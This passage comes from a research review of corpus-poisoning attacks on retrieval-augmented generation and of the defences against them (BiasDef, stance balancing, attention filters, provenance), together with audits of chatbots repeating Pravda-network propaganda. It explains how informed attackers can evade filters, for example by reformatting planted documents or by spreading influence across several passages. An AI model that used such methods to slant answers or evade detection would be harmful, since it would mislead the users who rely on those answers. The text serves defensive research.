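Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification in RAG*, took a different route. They studied an attack that promotes social stereotypes, partly by altering embeddings directly so that planted documents move closer to the question. As a defence, they add random noise to the question's embedding several times and run a search with each version. They then favour documents that keep appearing near the top:

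$$\text{score}(d)=\omega_1 f(d)+\frac{\omega_2}{\bar r(d)}$$

Here $f(d)$ is the fraction of searches that return document $d$, $\bar r(d)$ is its average rank in those searches, and $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are weights. A document placed to match one exact embedding should drop out of the results when the embedding changes.

The results were mixed even for stereotypes. On positively framed questions about gender, the method cut the share of stereotyped answers by about half for Llama 3 but raised it by 11% for GPT-4o-mini. Wang and colleagues got better results by adding a second stage, which counts stereotyped descriptions in the retrieved documents and adds fairness instructions to the prompt.

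An ordinary argument about a controversy should still rank well after noise is added to the question's embedding, since it is relevant to many nearby versions of the question. The scoring rule may even favour it for ranking consistently. Wu and Saxena used noise with the same magnitude as the question's embedding. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random noise is nearly at right angles to the original embedding, so the cosine similarity between the original and altered questions falls to about 0.71. Searches that far from the original question also risk returning irrelevant text.

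The results for query perturbation are hard to reconcile. With five or ten planted passages, the method reportedly reduced the planted share of the top five to 19% to 20%, about the same as BiasDef. Yet answers shifted 8.2 times as far as with BiasDef and nearly as far as with no defence, and relevant genuine passages were about as scarce as with no defence. If the planted share had fallen to a fifth, the answers should have shifted much less. The shift in answers is the more relevant measure, and it suggests that the method barely worked.

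#### Agreement between passages

Three other defences use the set of passages to detect false answers. RobustRAG has the generator answer from each passage separately, then combines the answers so that a few bad passages cannot control the result. TrustRAG groups passages by similarity, removes suspicious ones, and uses the model's own knowledge to help settle conflicts. GRADA links similar passages in a network and ranks well-connected ones higher, much as Google's original PageRank did with web pages.

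These methods can work well on factual questions. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested RobustRAG and TrustRAG on 100 questions from the Natural Questions set. The simpler version of the PoisonedRAG attack produced the attacker's false answer 62% of the time with no defence, 31% with RobustRAG and 5% with TrustRAG.

Each method depends on a feature of false answers that one-sided passages may lack. RobustRAG relies on most passages supporting the right answer, but on a disputed question the planted side may be the majority. It also has to call the generator separately for every passage. TrustRAG can compare a false name with what the model learned in training, but a true argument for one side contains no error for it to find. Yang and colleagues point out that one-sided passages can be close in content to genuine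 ones, so methods that look for outliers or isolated passages may miss them. GRADA could even help an attacker whose passages resemble one another, since they would raise each other's scores.

When Zhang and colleagues expanded the corpus with more passages containing the correct answer, the same attack's success rate fell from 62% to 11%, and to 3% when they added still more. A disputed question has no correct answer to add, but more genuine passages on both sides could dilute the planted ones in the same way if they ranked as highly.

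### BiasDef

BiasDef looks for a group of passages that are both unusually relevant to the question and unusually slanted in one direction. It measures each candidate passage's similarity to the question and gives it a polarization score, which is its position along the main direction in which the candidates' embeddings differ. It then ranks the passages by similarity, splits the ranking after each passage in turn, starting from the top, and checks how much the polarization scores above and below the split differ.

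The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. BiasDef divides the polarization scale into intervals. If $P(i)$ is the share of passages above the cut that fall in interval $i$, and $Q(i)$ the share of those below it, then

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The result is zero when the two groups are spread identically and grows as they separate. A small constant added to every share prevents division by zero.

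In a hypothetical set of 20 candidates, the five most relevant are planted and all have high polarization scores, while the 15 genuine ones all have low scores. With two intervals and a constant of 0.01, the divergence at three possible cuts is as follows.

| Cut after | Above the cut | Below the cut | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd passage | 3 planted | 2 planted, 15 genuine | 2.00 |
| 5th passage | 5 planted | 15 genuine | 4.52 |
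| 8th passage | 5 planted, 3 genuine | 12 genuine | 2.22 |

The peak is at the cut that separates the planted passages from the rest. The two groups become more alike if the cut is higher, which leaves some planted passages among the genuine ones, or lower, which puts genuine passages among the planted ones.

Real passages overlap more than this, so BiasDef makes two corrections. First, it takes the passages above the cut whose polarization scores are closest to those below, and removes them from the suspect group if doing so makes the groups differ more. This helps keep genuine passages that happen to be very relevant. Second, it adds passages from below the cut whose embeddings lie close to the suspect group, measured by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the group varies in each direction. This catches planted passages that ranked lower than the others. BiasDef then discards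 the suspect group and sends the five most relevant remaining passages to the generator.

#### The theorem

Wu and Saxena prove that the KL divergence has a local maximum at the correct cut if three conditions hold. Every planted passage must be more similar to the question than every genuine one. The polarization scores of the planted passages must all lie above, or all below, those of the genuine passages. The intervals must be narrow enough that none contains both kinds of passage.

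Real data rarely show this full separation on both measures. Even on the controversial questions, 12% to 14% of the planted passages lacked at least one of the two properties. The filter's axis also differs from the attacker's, so passages that are extreme on one may be less extreme on the other. The theorem guarantees only a local maximum, and there may be others. It also does not cover the two corrections, so the only evidence for their value is experimental.

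#### Results

With BiasDef, five or ten planted passages filled 19% to 20% of the top five places instead of more than 90%. A single planted passage filled 4% of the places on average, so it still reached the generator for about one question in five.

Planted passages filled an average of one place in five, but the number varied widely between questions. BiasDef removed every planted passage from the top five for over 70% of questions. If that also holds at the two higher doses, the remaining questions averaged more than three planted passages out of five. The filter would then usually work completely or fail badly, and a user could not tell which had happened.

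BiasDef also removes some useful passages. When there was no attack, relevant genuine passages made up 56% of the top five with the filter and 64% without it. This is probably because the published procedure always looks for the best way to divide the passages, so it can flag some as suspect even in a clean set. Under attack, the share with BiasDef was between 48% and 60%, far higher than the 1% to 7% without a defence at the higher doses.

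On clean data, the average lean of answers was 0.069 with the filter and 0.060 without it. Wu and Saxena take this small difference as a sign that BiasDef does not remove genuine passages merely for having strong views. But an average could hide losses on individual questions. If the genuine passages most relevant to a question all favoured one side, BiasDef could mistake them for an attack.

The filter greatly reduced the shift in the answers. The headline figure is a nearly ninefold reduction, but this seems to be an average of ratios, which gives a lot of weight to cases where the remaining shift was tiny. With five passages pushing in the negative direction, the shift fell from about 0.075 to about 0.019, or roughly fourfold. The filter also worked with Llama 3 and GPT-4.1 as generators, but on Reddit conversations it reduced the shift only two- to threefold. It added an average of 465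 milliseconds per question, compared with several seconds to generate an answer.

#### Which passages evade it

Wu and Saxena also recorded how often planted passages got past the filter, counting those that were both highly relevant and clearly slanted separately from the rest.

| Planted passages | Evasion, both properties | Evasion, one or both missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26–29% | 86–93% |
| 5 | 19–20% | 60–67% |
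| 10 | 9–11% | 31–32% |

Larger groups were easier to catch, as expected of a method that looks for clusters. Less relevant or less extreme passages were about three times as likely to be missed.

Wu and Saxena did not test an attacker who knew about the filter. Their planted passages all came from an attack that picks the most extreme stance available, which is the feature BiasDef searches for. An informed attacker could try to evade the filter with a milder slant. That would probably move answers less, but they did not measure how much less.

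### Stance balancing

BiasDef is designed to restore the selection that the retriever would have made without an attack. If the corpus was already lopsided before the attack, even a perfect filter of this kind wouldn't correct that. Yang and colleagues instead try to balance the selection whatever caused the imbalance, so their method doesn't need to identify planted passages.

#### The quota

A classifier labels each of the top 20 passages as for, against or neutral on the question. The system then takes the two highest-ranked passages in favour, the two highest-ranked against and one neutral passage. If any group falls short, the system continues down the ranking to the 50th passage. If there are still fewer than five, it fills the remaining places with the next highest-ranked passages, whatever their stance. Finally, it adds the instruction, tested earlier on its own, to weigh the best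 evidence on each side.

The classifier is a version of RoBERTa, a 355-million-parameter language model small enough to run locally. Yang and colleagues trained it on 1,898 texts about their 42 topics, plus a paraphrase of each, and always tested it on topics left out of its training. It labelled 90.5% of the planted passages correctly. It recognised neutral texts best, with an F1 score of 0.973 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Its scores for the other two groups were about 0.85, and in most of its errors it mistook one side for the other.

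These conditions favoured the classifier. The neutral texts came from Wikipedia and the others from a site that collects arguments, so the classifier could have learned to tell the two styles apart. The planted passages were reworked from arguments on that same site. Accuracy might well be lower on the open web, where news reports, company pages and forum posts mix argument with description.

#### Results

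At the highest dose, the full method moved the stance score from +0.373 to +0.024 when the passages were in favour, and from −0.325 to +0.019 when they were against. At all four doses and in both directions, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining lean included zero. The evidence of improvement was weak at the lowest dose, where there was less lean to remove.

Most of the improvement came from the quota. At the two highest doses, the instruction alone reduced the lean by 0.019 to 0.130, whereas the quota alone reduced it by 0.186 to 0.287. The quota alone still left a score of +0.153 at the highest dose in favour, so the instruction does help once both sides are present.

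With the quota, the five passages included slightly more planted ones than with MMR, averaging 1.18 in the "in favour" test and 0.99 in the "against" test. Yet in the "against" test, the quota alone produced a score of +0.038, compared with −0.148 for MMR, probably because it also supplied passages on the other side. In the "in favour" test, the difference in score between the two methods was too small to be clear.

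Yang and colleagues repeated the test with four other generators. Passages in favour had pushed the generators' scores to between +0.318 and +0.495, and the full method reduced these to between +0.045 and +0.063. For three of the four, the interval still excluded zero, so a small lean towards "for" remained, and the experiment doesn't show what caused it. When the passages were against, no clear lean remained.

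The method also improved answers when there was no attack. GPT-5.4 rated pairs of answers without being told which one used the method. The average score for coverage of relevant arguments was 4.5 out of 5 with the method and 4.0 without it. Two people who rated 50 of the pairs also preferred the method's answers on coverage. Ratings for accuracy and support from sources hardly changed.

Stance balancing takes little computation because it makes no extra calls to the large model. Classifying 20 passages took 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time needed to generate an answer, and 954 milliseconds (about 16%) on an ordinary processor. The full search through 50 passages would take nearly four seconds on an ordinary processor, but the system runs it only when a group has too few passages.

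#### When the quota goes wrong

In the final selections, at least one of the five passages was misclassified for 30.5% of questions in the "in favour" test and 23.3% in the "against" test. These questions did not show a clearly larger lean under the full method, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

Such errors can still make the selection worse. The two mislabelled voting machine passages described earlier filled both places reserved for the opposing side, so the generator received four passages in favour, one neutral and none against. The defence had raised the number of planted passages from three to four.

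Whether the quota can be filled also depends on the corpus. It could not be filled in 10 of 420 cases, all because the top 50 passages included no neutral one. The birth control question described earlier was one of these cases.

The tests included no case in which one side was missing altogether. The corpus held an average of about 18 arguments on each side of every topic, so opposing material was always available. Without any opposing passages, the rule would take two passages in favour and one neutral, then fill the last two places by rank. An attacker who had planted several passages in favour could fill both places, leaving the generator with four in favour and none against. A smaller or more specialised corpus would give the rule fewer passages to choose from.

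### False balance on settled questions

A fixed quota would do harm when the evidence has largely settled a question. If a user asked whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents, a system following this rule would search as far as the 50th passage for two disputing its safety, and give them as much space as two supporting it. The answer could then make a well-established finding look evenly disputed. Broadcasters create the same problem when they pair a scientist with a contrarian.

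The quota could also help an attacker on such a question. A planted passage against the vaccine would normally have to outrank a large body of genuine material. But because the quota reserves space for opposing passages, two planted ones ranked anywhere in the top 50 could take two of the five places if few genuine passages opposed the vaccine.

Yang and colleagues' method is meant for contested questions, where more than one side has real supporting arguments. That scope fits their experiment, which covered only controversies. The added instruction is also conditional, since the model is told to reflect a balance "if the question is genuinely contested".

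But a working system receives both settled and contested questions, and the method has no step for telling them apart. Someone would have to add one, and its errors would either create false balance on settled questions or leave contested ones unprotected. People also disagree about which questions are settled, and those who want to reopen one have a reason to make it look contested. The experiment included no settled questions, so it did not measure how often the instruction would prevent false balance.

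BiasDef avoids this problem because it has no quota to fill. If nearly all the genuine passages support the vaccine's safety, the filter should remove a small group of highly relevant passages against it. Its weakness is that it accepts whatever balance the corpus already has. Operators therefore have more reason to choose a filter like BiasDef if they expect attacks on settled questions, and more reason to choose balancing if their sources are lopsided on contested ones. Neither study tested the two methods together.

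## What theory says about detecting an informed adversary

Most of the attackers in those tests wrote their passages without knowing which filter they would face. A determined attacker could find out, since researchers publish their filters and often the code. To catch such an attacker, a filter must detect a feature that planted passages cannot avoid having, and researchers disagree about whether such a feature exists.

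### The argument that influence leaves a trace

Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, argue that detection is possible. Suppose nine of ten retrieved passages support the right answer and one supports a wrong answer. If the model gives the wrong answer, that one passage must have outweighed the other nine. A defender who can measure each passage's influence should be able to find it.

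They define stealth through a game. A referee picks a question and prepares two sets of retrieved passages, one clean and one that includes the attacker's passages. The defender receives both in random order and has to say which is poisoned. Guessing wins half the time, so the defender's advantage is

$$\text{Adv}=\left|\Pr[\text{defender wins}]-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

An attack is perfectly stealthy if no defender with realistic computing power can detect it better than by guessing. The attacker knows everything about the system but can plant only a limited share of the retrieved passages.

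To measure influence, Choudhary and colleagues use attention, the weights a language model gives to each token of its input as it writes each token of its answer. They average these weights across the model and add up those that go to each passage. (One version counts only a passage's five or ten highest-weighted tokens, so that long passages do not score higher just for being long.) With $S(d_i)$ for the total of passage $d_i$, the score is its percentage share:

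$$\text{score}(d_t)=100\times\frac{S(d_t)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}S(d_i)}$$

Ten equally influential passages would score 10 each, and the variance of their scores would be zero. If the variance is above 26.2, a threshold set from clean examples, the filter removes the highest-scoring passage and calculates again. It stops when the variance is low enough or when it has removed as many passages as the defender expects an attacker to plant.

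The tests used factual questions, usually with one planted passage among ten. Counting only attacks that had fooled the undefended system, the defender won the game 78% of the time. The rate ranged from 41%, which is worse than guessing, to 99%. The reported gain of up to about 20 points comes from the filter's best result, in which the model answered 77.2% of questions correctly when attacked with a hidden command, compared with 57.0% for RobustRAG. On the same questions and against the same attack, but with Llama 3.1 as the generator, RobustRAG led by 17 points.

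Choudhary and colleagues then attacked their own filter with passages tuned to keep the false answer while evening out the attention. These attacks succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% at most, compared with 4% to 13% for the ordinary version. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because the tuned attacks covered only 20 questions per dataset, and the selection favored questions on which earlier attacks had worked. Tuning took up to five hours per question, roughly a thousand times as long as the ordinary attack, and required access to the model and the exact genuine passages. *Through the Stealth Lens* therefore concludes that "cheap, effective attacks remain detectable".

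The measurements support that conclusion for the attacks tested. Choudhary and colleagues also argue that the trade-off between effectiveness and stealth is fundamental, but do not prove it. They describe attention as a proxy for influence, not a causal measure. They leave open whether an attack's trace could exist mathematically but take too much computation to find.

### When no passage stands out

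The argument depends on three conditions that Choudhary and colleagues state explicitly. Planted passages must be a minority of those retrieved, the genuine passages must agree on one correct answer, and the planted text must contain or strongly imply the attacker's answer. On a disputed question, the genuine passages disagree, so a planted passage only has to add support for one side, not outweigh a consensus.

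Suppose the generator in Yang and colleagues' study gives its five passages equal weight, so that the answer's stance is the average of theirs. Replacing a neutral passage with one in favour would then raise the stance score by 0.2. At the highest dose, the generator received an average of 1.74 planted passages in favour, which predicts a rise of 0.35. The measured rise was 0.33. For passages against, the predicted fall was 0.28 and the measured fall was 0.37. This model is crude, partly because the displaced passages may not have been neutral on average, but it shows that shifts of about this size do not require any passage to have unusual influence.

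Splitting the influence also weakens the filter's signal. In the hypothetical cases below, the planted passages together receive 40% of the attention paid to ten passages, and the genuine ones share the rest equally.

| Planted passages | Score of each planted passage | Score of each genuine passage | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6.7 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 7.5 | 25 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A single planted passage is obvious, two are close to the threshold of 26.2, and four are indistinguishable from the genuine passages, though still a minority.

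Experiments with false answers support the same conclusion. When Choudhary and colleagues planted four passages out of ten, an attack that the filter had mostly stopped succeeded about 33% of the time. In *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an attack that spread its influence across several passages got past the attention filter 90.4% of the time and produced the false answer 72.3% of the time.

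None of these studies tested the attention filter on true but one-sided passages. Wu and Saxena state that opinion manipulation causes no abnormal attention patterns, but they did not test this. The filter might catch a one-sided passage that answers the question so directly that the model relies on little else, but there is no general reason to expect it to catch several passages that each contribute an ordinary argument.

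Gong and colleagues left voting methods such as RobustRAG out of their DiscourseFlip tests for a related reason: favouring the majority view can amplify polarization.

### Intent is not in the text

A planted passage can be word for word what a sincere advocate would publish. A detector that reads only the text must treat identical passages identically, so it cannot tell which one came from an attacker. This much is certain, and a standard result in statistics extends it to passages that are merely similar. Suppose a detector sees one passage that is equally likely to come from an attacker or from a sincere advocate. If $P$ and $A$ are the probability distributions of the texts that the two produce, the best possible detector is right with probability

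$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,\text{TV}(P,A)$$

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. At a distance of 0.1, the best possible detector would be right only 55% of the time.

None of these studies estimates the distance for text that is true but one-sided. In most experiments, language models wrote the planted passages and may have given them a recognisable style, but sincere advocates use language models too.

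A set of passages can reveal an imbalance that a single passage cannot. Detecting this bias does not establish that there was an attack, because a charity that published twenty clear pages about its cause could produce the same imbalance.

Wu and Saxena's definition of bias combines the two. They measure bias as the change in polarization score between the clean and the poisoned corpus, and describe the threat as a "covert, unauthorized redistribution" of the stances retrieved. The score can measure the redistribution, but whether it was covert or unauthorized depends on who caused it and how. An operator also may not have a clean corpus to compare against. An older copy could serve as one, but the differences would include every honest change in the debate since the copy was made.

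How much this matters depends on the remedy, because banning an author or deleting a website's pages from the corpus requires evidence of intent, while stance balancing needs only evidence of an imbalance.

People also find it hard to identify an attack. Gong and colleagues asked one group of students to look for manipulation in answers that DiscourseFlip had slanted. When the target was Joe Biden, 22% correctly identified him as the target, and another 52% suspected manipulation but thought it was aimed at something else. When the target was the basketball player LeBron James, the figures were 7% and 41%. Everyone in the group saw slanted answers, so the study cannot show how many would have suspected manipulation in a system that had not been attacked.

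### Few attacks, many false alarms

The defender in the game knows that one of two sets is poisoned. An operator who scans a whole corpus faces much longer odds. Suppose 100 passages out of a million are planted, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It raises 90 correct alarms and 49,995 false ones, so only 0.18% of its alarms are right. In general, if a share $p$ of passages are planted, and the detector flags a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, then

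$$\Pr(\text{planted}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}$$

For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one genuine passage in 11,000. This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, but its numbers are invented for illustration. None of these studies estimates how many planted passages a real corpus contains.

A detector's alarms are more likely to be correct when it searches where planted passages are concentrated. In the earlier example of 30 genuine passages and 7 planted ones on voting machines, the same detector would raise about 6.3 correct alarms and 1.5 false ones on average, so 81% of its alarms would be correct.

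However, a false-alarm rate of 5% is unrealistic for a controversial topic if the detector responds to one-sidedness. Suppose 20 of the 30 genuine passages argue for one side, and the detector flags 90% of those too. That adds 18 false alarms, and only about a quarter of all the alarms are correct. The detector finds one-sided passages, but a flagged one is no more likely to be planted than any other one-sided passage.

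The harm from a false alarm also varies. The attention filter removed at least one passage from 24% of clean sets, but accuracy without an attack fell by only 4 to 6 percentage points because the other passages usually supported the same answer. On a disputed question, the filter might remove the only passage supporting one side. If people had to review each alarm, tens of thousands of false ones would make the detector useless.

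### What it costs to adapt

Once attackers know how a filter scores passages, they can treat a good score as one more requirement. They look for the passage $d$ that moves the answer most, provided that it ranks high enough and gets past the filter:

$$\max_d\ \text{effect}(d)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{sim}(q,d)>t_k(q),\qquad f(d)\le\theta$$

Here $t_k(q)$ is the similarity score the passage has to beat, $f$ is the filter's score and $\theta$ is its threshold. An extra condition can never help the attacker, because it only removes options, but how much it hurts the attacker has to be measured.

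Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) report the clearest measurements in *TriShieldRAG*. Their defence screens documents as they enter the corpus, reranks the retrieved ones by estimated trustworthiness, and compares answers from three language models. They tested it on a corpus of 2.68 million passages, first with the original PoisonedRAG documents and then with versions that made the same false claims in a different format. The table gives the share of questions for which the attack produced its false answer.

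| Attack | No defence | With the three-part defence |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 79% | 1% |
| Reformatted documents | 56% | 62% |

The reformatted versions did 23 points worse against an undefended system, presumably because they matched the questions less closely. But reformatting got all 500 test documents past the first screen, and the rest of the defence then gave no protection. Mohanty and colleagues had calculated that the later stages would work as long as planted passages were fewer than half of those retrieved. When they measured the limit on three corpora, it was 21%, 25% and 56%.

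Other filters have been harder to evade. Attackers used hours of computing per question to try to evade the attention filter, and most of their attempts still failed. The fluency requirement in the *SilentRetrieval* attack was easier to meet. All of these measurements concern false answers.

To avoid detection, an attacker planting biased passages would probably have to make them less extreme in stance or less relevant. Wu and Saxena argue that the attacker cannot avoid this trade-off, because BiasDef detects the same extreme stance and high relevance that make a passage effective. Their theoretical bounds on BiasDef's errors tighten as planted and genuine passages differ more in stance, which supports the claim that extreme passages are easier to detect. The claim that a milder slant would move answers less is still untested.

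They add that avoiding detection would require precise knowledge of the genuine passages, which they assume the attacker lacks. That assumption is weak on the open web, where anyone can read the pages that rank well for a question and many AI systems cite the pages they used. An attacker could also compensate for a milder slant by planting more passages. To settle this, researchers would need to vary the strength of the slant and measure both how often the passages escape the filter and how much they still shift the answers.

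### Evidence from outside the text

A passage's publisher, its publication date, and the other material published alongside it may reveal things that its wording cannot. Such evidence could help even if each piece is weak. The hypothetical detector is 18 times as likely to flag a planted passage as a genuine one (90% against 5%). If a second, independent signal were equally strong, about 3% of the passages flagged by both would be planted, up from 0.18% with the detector alone. With a third such signal, 37% of the passages flagged by all three would be planted.

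This works only if the signals are independent. The three language models in TriShieldRAG came from different companies but received the same retrieved passages, so planted text could mislead all of them at once. In one test, their agreement reached 0.96 out of 1 while the attack succeeded almost every time.

Provenance, the record of where a text came from and who has changed it, is harder to alter by rewording, but there is little research on it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts 64 papers mainly about attacks, 42 of them on attacks against the corpus, but only four mainly about protecting the corpus or tracing bad answers back to it. Two of the four record provenance, one with cryptographic proof linking an answer to its evidence. The other two look for the passages responsible after a bad answer.

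A cryptographic record can prove that a page is unaltered and came from a particular publisher, but not why the publisher wrote it. Tracing starts only after someone recognises an answer as bad, and people may never recognise the problem in an answer that is polite and accurate but one-sided. TriShieldRAG included provenance in its trust ranking and still failed against the reformatted documents. That result is for the whole defence, so it does not show how well provenance would work alone.

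Timing and coordination might be better evidence of intent. Seven pages on one controversy, published in the same week by new accounts that had never written about anything else, would look suspicious even if each page were unremarkable. Examining pages together might also expose a campaign like DiscourseFlip, which spreads its slant over many related questions. But honest campaigners coordinate too, and a court ruling or an election can prompt many people to write at once. A patient attacker could also use older accounts and publish over several months, though this would take more time and money. None of these studies tested whether timing or links between accounts can help find planted passages.

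## Evidence from real news sources and public chatbots

Researchers who plant passages in a corpus can compare the answers with and without them, but someone watching a public chatbot sees only the answers and perhaps a list of links. Those answers can be one-sided even without an attacker, because news outlets select which facts to report and a model that summarises several outlets keeps only some of those facts.

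### Facts from left, centre and right

Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, gave models politically balanced sources and traced which facts reached the answer. The sources were 1,907 sets of three articles from AllSides, a website that rates the leaning of news outlets. Each set covered one issue, with one article each from the left, the centre and the right, and a question that any of the three could answer.

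GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, first answered each question from one article at a time, and software split those answers into about 71,400 short facts. Around 47,000 of them appeared on more than one side. Of the rest, the software marked about 5,200 as slanted, meaning their selection or emphasis could sway a reader. Slanted facts can be true, so covert bias relies on much the same material.

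Five models then answered with all three articles provided as input. One question was how Dan Bishop's ties to Donald Trump had influenced his victory in a North Carolina congressional election. The answer focused on a Trump rally featured in the Fox News article and mentioned only briefly the election fraud controversy emphasised in the centrist outlet's article.

Llama 2 (7B) reproduced more than half of the slanted facts: 55% of those from the left, 57% from the centre and 60% from the right, compared with 48% of all other facts. In a smaller test on 500 questions, eight models with up to 72 billion parameters all showed the same pattern. The comparison is rough because many questions had no slanted facts from a given side, but it gives no sign that models filter such facts out. Slanted facts accounted for 8% to 12% of the facts in the answers.

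Lai and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that models amplify slanted facts from the right more than those from the centre. The gap was between 0.9 and 3.1 percentage points in the four models they compared, and all four confidence intervals included zero. Several newer models reproduced slanted facts from the centre most often. The labels are also uncertain because agreement between the software and human annotators was only moderate (a kappa of 0.45), though the annotators agreed even less with one another.

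Attempts to remove the slant also removed much of the other information from the answers. When the researchers trained two models to avoid slanted facts, the slanted share of the answers fell to between a quarter and a third of its former level. But the share of other facts that the answers covered fell from 45% to 23% for one model and from 54% to 21% for the other.

### What models add to the news

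A lean can also enter through sentences that the source doesn't support. *Directional Hallucinations* (Wang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) used 21,727 US political articles from the QBias collection, published between 2012 and 2022. Four models answered one question about each article, with instructions to use only that article. Software then compared every sentence of the answers with the article. It flagged 7.8% of GPT-4o-mini's sentences as unsupported or contradicted, compared with about 14% of those from Llama 3 and Mistral and 21.3% of those from DeepSeek.

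A classifier labelled 67.5% of these unsupported sentences as left-leaning, and 63.2% even when the source article leaned right. Wang and colleagues infer that models default to left-leaning assumptions from their training when they stop following the source.

That may be so, but the classifier alone could have produced the result. It had to label every sentence left or right, though it was trained on whole articles. Its F1 score on articles was 0.74. A classifier that recognised 92% of left-leaning text and 57% of right-leaning text would get about that score, and it would label 67.5% of an evenly divided set as left-leaning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a difference in accuracy between the two sides. Running the classifier on the sentences that the articles did support would have been a useful check.

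The three open models were also less certain about their next word when writing unsupported sentences, which might help a system flag those sentences. Flagging them would do little against one-sided passages, because an answer that repeats such passages faithfully is fully supported by its sources.

### Noticing a planted shift

A shift caused by planted passages would have to stand out from these existing leans and random variation. When Lai and colleagues repeated their test on 100 questions using the same articles, the share of one side's slanted facts that a model reproduced varied by up to 7 percentage points between runs.

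Suppose 40 of 100 answers favour a policy one month and 50 of 100 do the next. If the answers are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. With 400 answers a month and the same percentages, that falls to less than 1%. An auditor who asks enough questions could therefore detect such a shift, but would still have to work out whether planted passages, a new model version or a change in the news caused it.

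### Political use and the Pravda network

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, 21% of US adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, according to AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026). Nobody knows how many of the AI answers drew on slanted pages.

Audits of public chatbots have concentrated on state propaganda, especially from the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. The network had about 150 domains in early 2025, and the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that it published 3.6 million articles a year. Yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit concluded that the network probably existed to influence AI models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

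NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) drew wide attention to the network. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It presented each claim once as a neutral question, once as a question that assumed the claim was true, and once as a request from someone trying to spread it. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the false claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% did neither. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Trump's social network Truth Social, which he had not done, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact.

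About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers linked to Pravda articles containing false claims, so at least 95 of the answers that repeated one had no such link. Two of the chatbots don't cite sources, so the Pravda network may have influenced some of these answers without being cited. The false claims in others may have come from different websites or from the models' training.

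### Manipulation or a lack of better sources

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute both the size of the problem and its cause. On one day in April 2025, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from Britain and four times each from Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited one also warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation source, but about a third presented the site as one source among "conflicting reports".

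All 34 answers that cited Pravda sites were about obscure claims, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, rather than widely reported ones, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues therefore conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because their searches found little else on these topics, which reliable sources had barely covered. Such topics are called data voids. They argue that successful grooming would have affected all kinds of questions. They also doubt that the network is targeting data voids, since it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

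Differences in method explain part of the gap between 34% and 5%. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a propagandist, and NewsGuard counted a repeated claim as misinformation even if the answer added a caution. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using prompts designed to get around safeguards and for not publishing its full prompts or coding rules. Their own study is also limited. It repeated the same 13 questions, and its yes-or-no format may have made it easier for chatbots to reject a claim.

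The evidence on where Pravda pages get into chatbot answers is fairly convincing. A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), also found that inaccurate answers were more common where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. But such a shortage of reliable sources, known as a data void, does not rule out manipulation. A publisher that floods the web will have most success on topics that no reliable source has covered, whether or not it chose those topics. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes both false stories that spread so widely that they reach chatbots as a side effect and deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems.

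The disagreement matters for choosing a remedy. If gaps in reporting are the main problem, more coverage of neglected subjects should help, even if nobody can prove who tried to exploit the gaps. Blocking particular websites may only shift the problem to other sources. The Decoder reports NewsGuard's finding that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and turned to the network's posts on the Russian social platform VK. However, in a test by Alyukov and colleagues the following month, Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites. Different questions or versions of Copilot might explain the contradiction.

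### Broader questions and later audits

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, tested four chatbots in five languages on NATO, peace talks, military recruitment, refugees and war crimes. Russian state-attributed sources, which include state media and sites linked to intelligence agencies, appeared in 18% of the 300 answers. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for questions that assumed a pro-Russian view, and 24% for requests that demanded evidence for such a view.

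Only two links in the investigation led to the Pravda network. This fits the data-void account, since broad questions about the war have plenty of other sources. It also means most of the Russian sources reached the answers by other routes. For example, when asked in three languages for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited an article by the state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani website had republished, so blocking RT's own website would not have prevented the citation.

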